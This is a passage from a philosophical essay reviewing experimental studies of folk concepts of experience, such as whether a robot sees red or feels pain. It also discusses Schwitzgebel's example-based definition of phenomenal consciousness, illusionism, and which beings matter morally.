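Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) tried to avoid the ambiguity by asking whether the robot *experienced* red, and the answers were much the same. But Sytsma and Fischer found in *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical* that outside academic writing "experience" mostly refers to knowledge, sources of knowledge or public events. The new question may therefore have been no closer to what philosophers have in mind.

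The original pattern is robust, whatever it means. Most people still said that the robot saw the colour when experimenters first gave them puzzles that encourage careful thought, or printed the story so that it was hard to read. A project that repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy also confirmed that untrained people are more willing than philosophers to say that the robot saw red.

### Which states people group together

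Sytsma and Machery first suggested that untrained people attend to whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant, which would explain why they say that the robot sees but deny that it feels pain. This resembles Hacker's view that pain has a felt character and most seeing has none. Participants also seemed less willing to say that a robot could smell vomit or bananas than to say that it could smell something with no pleasant or unpleasant associations. Sytsma gave up the suggestion after further experiments, and now thinks that people regard colours as properties of objects and pains as properties of injured body parts.

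Surveys about pain give this some support. Reuter and Sytsma told participants about a soldier who says he felt no pain from a serious injury until the battle was over. Asked to choose, 70.2 per cent said that during the battle he had a pain he did not feel, and the rest said that he had no pain. In a related study, 65 per cent thought that a woman who seemed to feel a pain in her ankle might be hallucinating it. Most of these people would apparently reject Goff's statement that "a pain is a feeling".

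But they had no trouble with the idea of *feeling* a pain. Anyone who judges that the soldier has a pain he doesn't feel is distinguishing the pain from the feeling of it. So these results count against a common philosophical definition of pain, but not against the claim that the woman's burnt hand feels some way to her.

Other researchers have asked about many states at once. In 2007, Heather Gray and colleagues asked over 1,200 people which of two beings, such as a frog and a fetus, was more capable of feeling hunger, making plans and so on. The answers fell into two groups, one for feelings and the other for thought and action, roughly as philosophers would expect. Kara Weisman and colleagues instead had each person rate a single being, such as a beetle or a robot, on a long list of abilities, and found three groups. Pain went with hunger and fear, pride went with embarrassment, and *seeing*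 went with remembering and making choices. This fits the answers about the robot. In later studies, however, people put dreams and vivid imagination closer to pain and hunger. Reuter suggests that people may recognise colour experiences as felt states when they are thinking about a colourful dream, but not when thinking about a colourful object.

Wyrwa argues that all this leaves the question open. To find out whether people have the philosophers' concept, researchers would need to ask about every kind of state it covers, including emotions, thoughts and the sense of self, and about mental states it excludes. Wyrwa reviewed 16 papers and found that none did this. Asking about only two or three kinds of state isn't enough, because they have too much else in common. Seeing red and feeling pain, for example, both happen automatically and both carry information that helps a creature survive.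 Chalmers makes the related point that people might have one concept of felt pain and another of felt colour, but no single concept that covers both.

Surveys also give little reason to include anything non-physical in the datum. In a study by Rodrigo Díaz, 81 per cent of participants thought that brain activity fully explains feelings of pain. Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, found that ordinary people have a notion of felt qualities but regard them as physical, though the participants first had to learn what he meant by an "experiencer". In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), people answered the same questions about consciousness and digestion. They generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness.

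A child who says that her hand hurts has everything the felt claim requires. She doesn't need a category that groups pains with colours and dreams, and may never acquire one unless she studies philosophy. If Sytsma and Machery are right, this general category isn't obvious. That would be a problem for philosophers who think everyone already has the idea of phenomenal consciousness, but the child's pain would still be a datum.

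### Introducing the category by examples

Schwitzgebel uses his lists of positive and negative examples to introduce the general category, phenomenal consciousness. He says it is the "most folk psychologically obvious thing or feature" that the positive examples have. People easily introduce other terms this way. In Niikawa's example, someone who has never heard of koalas points at one and decides to call that kind of animal a "hug devil". He can then talk about koalas without knowing any zoology.

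Koalas are easier to point at, because it is fairly clear which animal the speaker means, whereas Schwitzgebel's positive examples share more than one feature. People can normally report their vivid emotions and sensory experiences and use them in reasoning, but they can't do this with the release of growth hormone, one of his negative examples. A reader could therefore sort many of the examples correctly and conclude that what the positive ones have in common is access. Schwitzgebel has to rely on the feel being more obvious than anything else they share.

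The robot studies are not a good test of whether the feature shared by Schwitzgebel's positive examples is obvious, because participants judged what a machine could do, while Schwitzgebel asks readers to compare their own states. Someone might notice what her pains and colour experiences have in common and still have unusual opinions about robots. A better test would be to give people his examples, ask what the positive ones share, and see how they classify new cases.

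*Pain Judgments and T tests* raises a more serious worry, which is that philosophers usually describe ordinary episodes and then assume that the qualities people notice in them are qualities of experience. Michael Tye, for instance, opens an encyclopedia entry with the examples of running his fingers over sandpaper and smelling a skunk. A reader who thinks that the roughness belongs to the sandpaper could accept the first example without suspecting that it was about her own mind.

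Illusionists have a similar complaint. Niikawa quotes Frankish as saying that philosophers teach the concept through "a sort of language game", in which pointing inwards is only one move. They also ask where the colour of an afterimage is, invite people to imagine zombies, explain that science has found colours to be "in" us, and add that feels are private and indescribable. Frankish thinks the concept comes from all of these moves together.

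Schwitzgebel leaves those other moves out, so by Niikawa's reasoning illusionists can accept that something fits his definition. When the woman attends to her burn and says "this", Frankish can say that she is attending to a physical state, while his critics can say that she is attending to a feel. The definition is neutral between these answers, because the "obvious feature" could be the state she is in or the quality it seems to her to have.

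Schwitzgebel wanted this neutrality, but it means realists can't use the definition to show that illusionists deny the obvious. They need a further argument that the state the woman attends to really has a feel and doesn't just seem to have one.

The definition also leaves some cases undecided, such as whether thinking feels like anything. Siewert gives the example of reading a passage without following it and then rereading it with understanding. He says his experience changes, and the change isn't only in what he sees or hears in his mind. Hacker thinks that thought isn't an experience, and mocks Chalmers for finding what Hacker calls a "leonine whiff" in thinking about lions. Schwitzgebel doesn't need to settle this, because people could agree that the burn is a clear case and growth hormone a clear non-case while leaving the question about thoughts open.

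### Which beings matter morally

Writers on moral standing commonly rely on the felt reading. In a 2017 report on which beings deserve moral concern, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, treated phenomenal consciousness as one widely accepted criterion among other plausible ones. On the felt reading, a newborn or a fish matters if it can feel pain, whatever it knows about its own states. Lipman's perspectival reading would include the same beings, because he ties subjective facts to experiences. The reading on which experience is given to someone would also include them, unless it required a creature to be aware of its pain *as its own*, which might exclude simple animals. A criterion that required knowledge could exclude newborns, if they feel pain but lack the concepts to know it. A reading that covers only access and judgement might include beings that the felt reading leaves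 out. Carruthers argues in *Suffering without Subjectivity* that a creature without phenomenal consciousness could still suffer harms that deserve sympathy. In earlier work, Carruthers held that pain harms a creature by frustrating its desire to be rid of the pain, and that this would matter even if the creature felt no disappointment. Carruthers admits that many people would resist this and that the harm is extremely thin, since it is only an unsatisfied desire.
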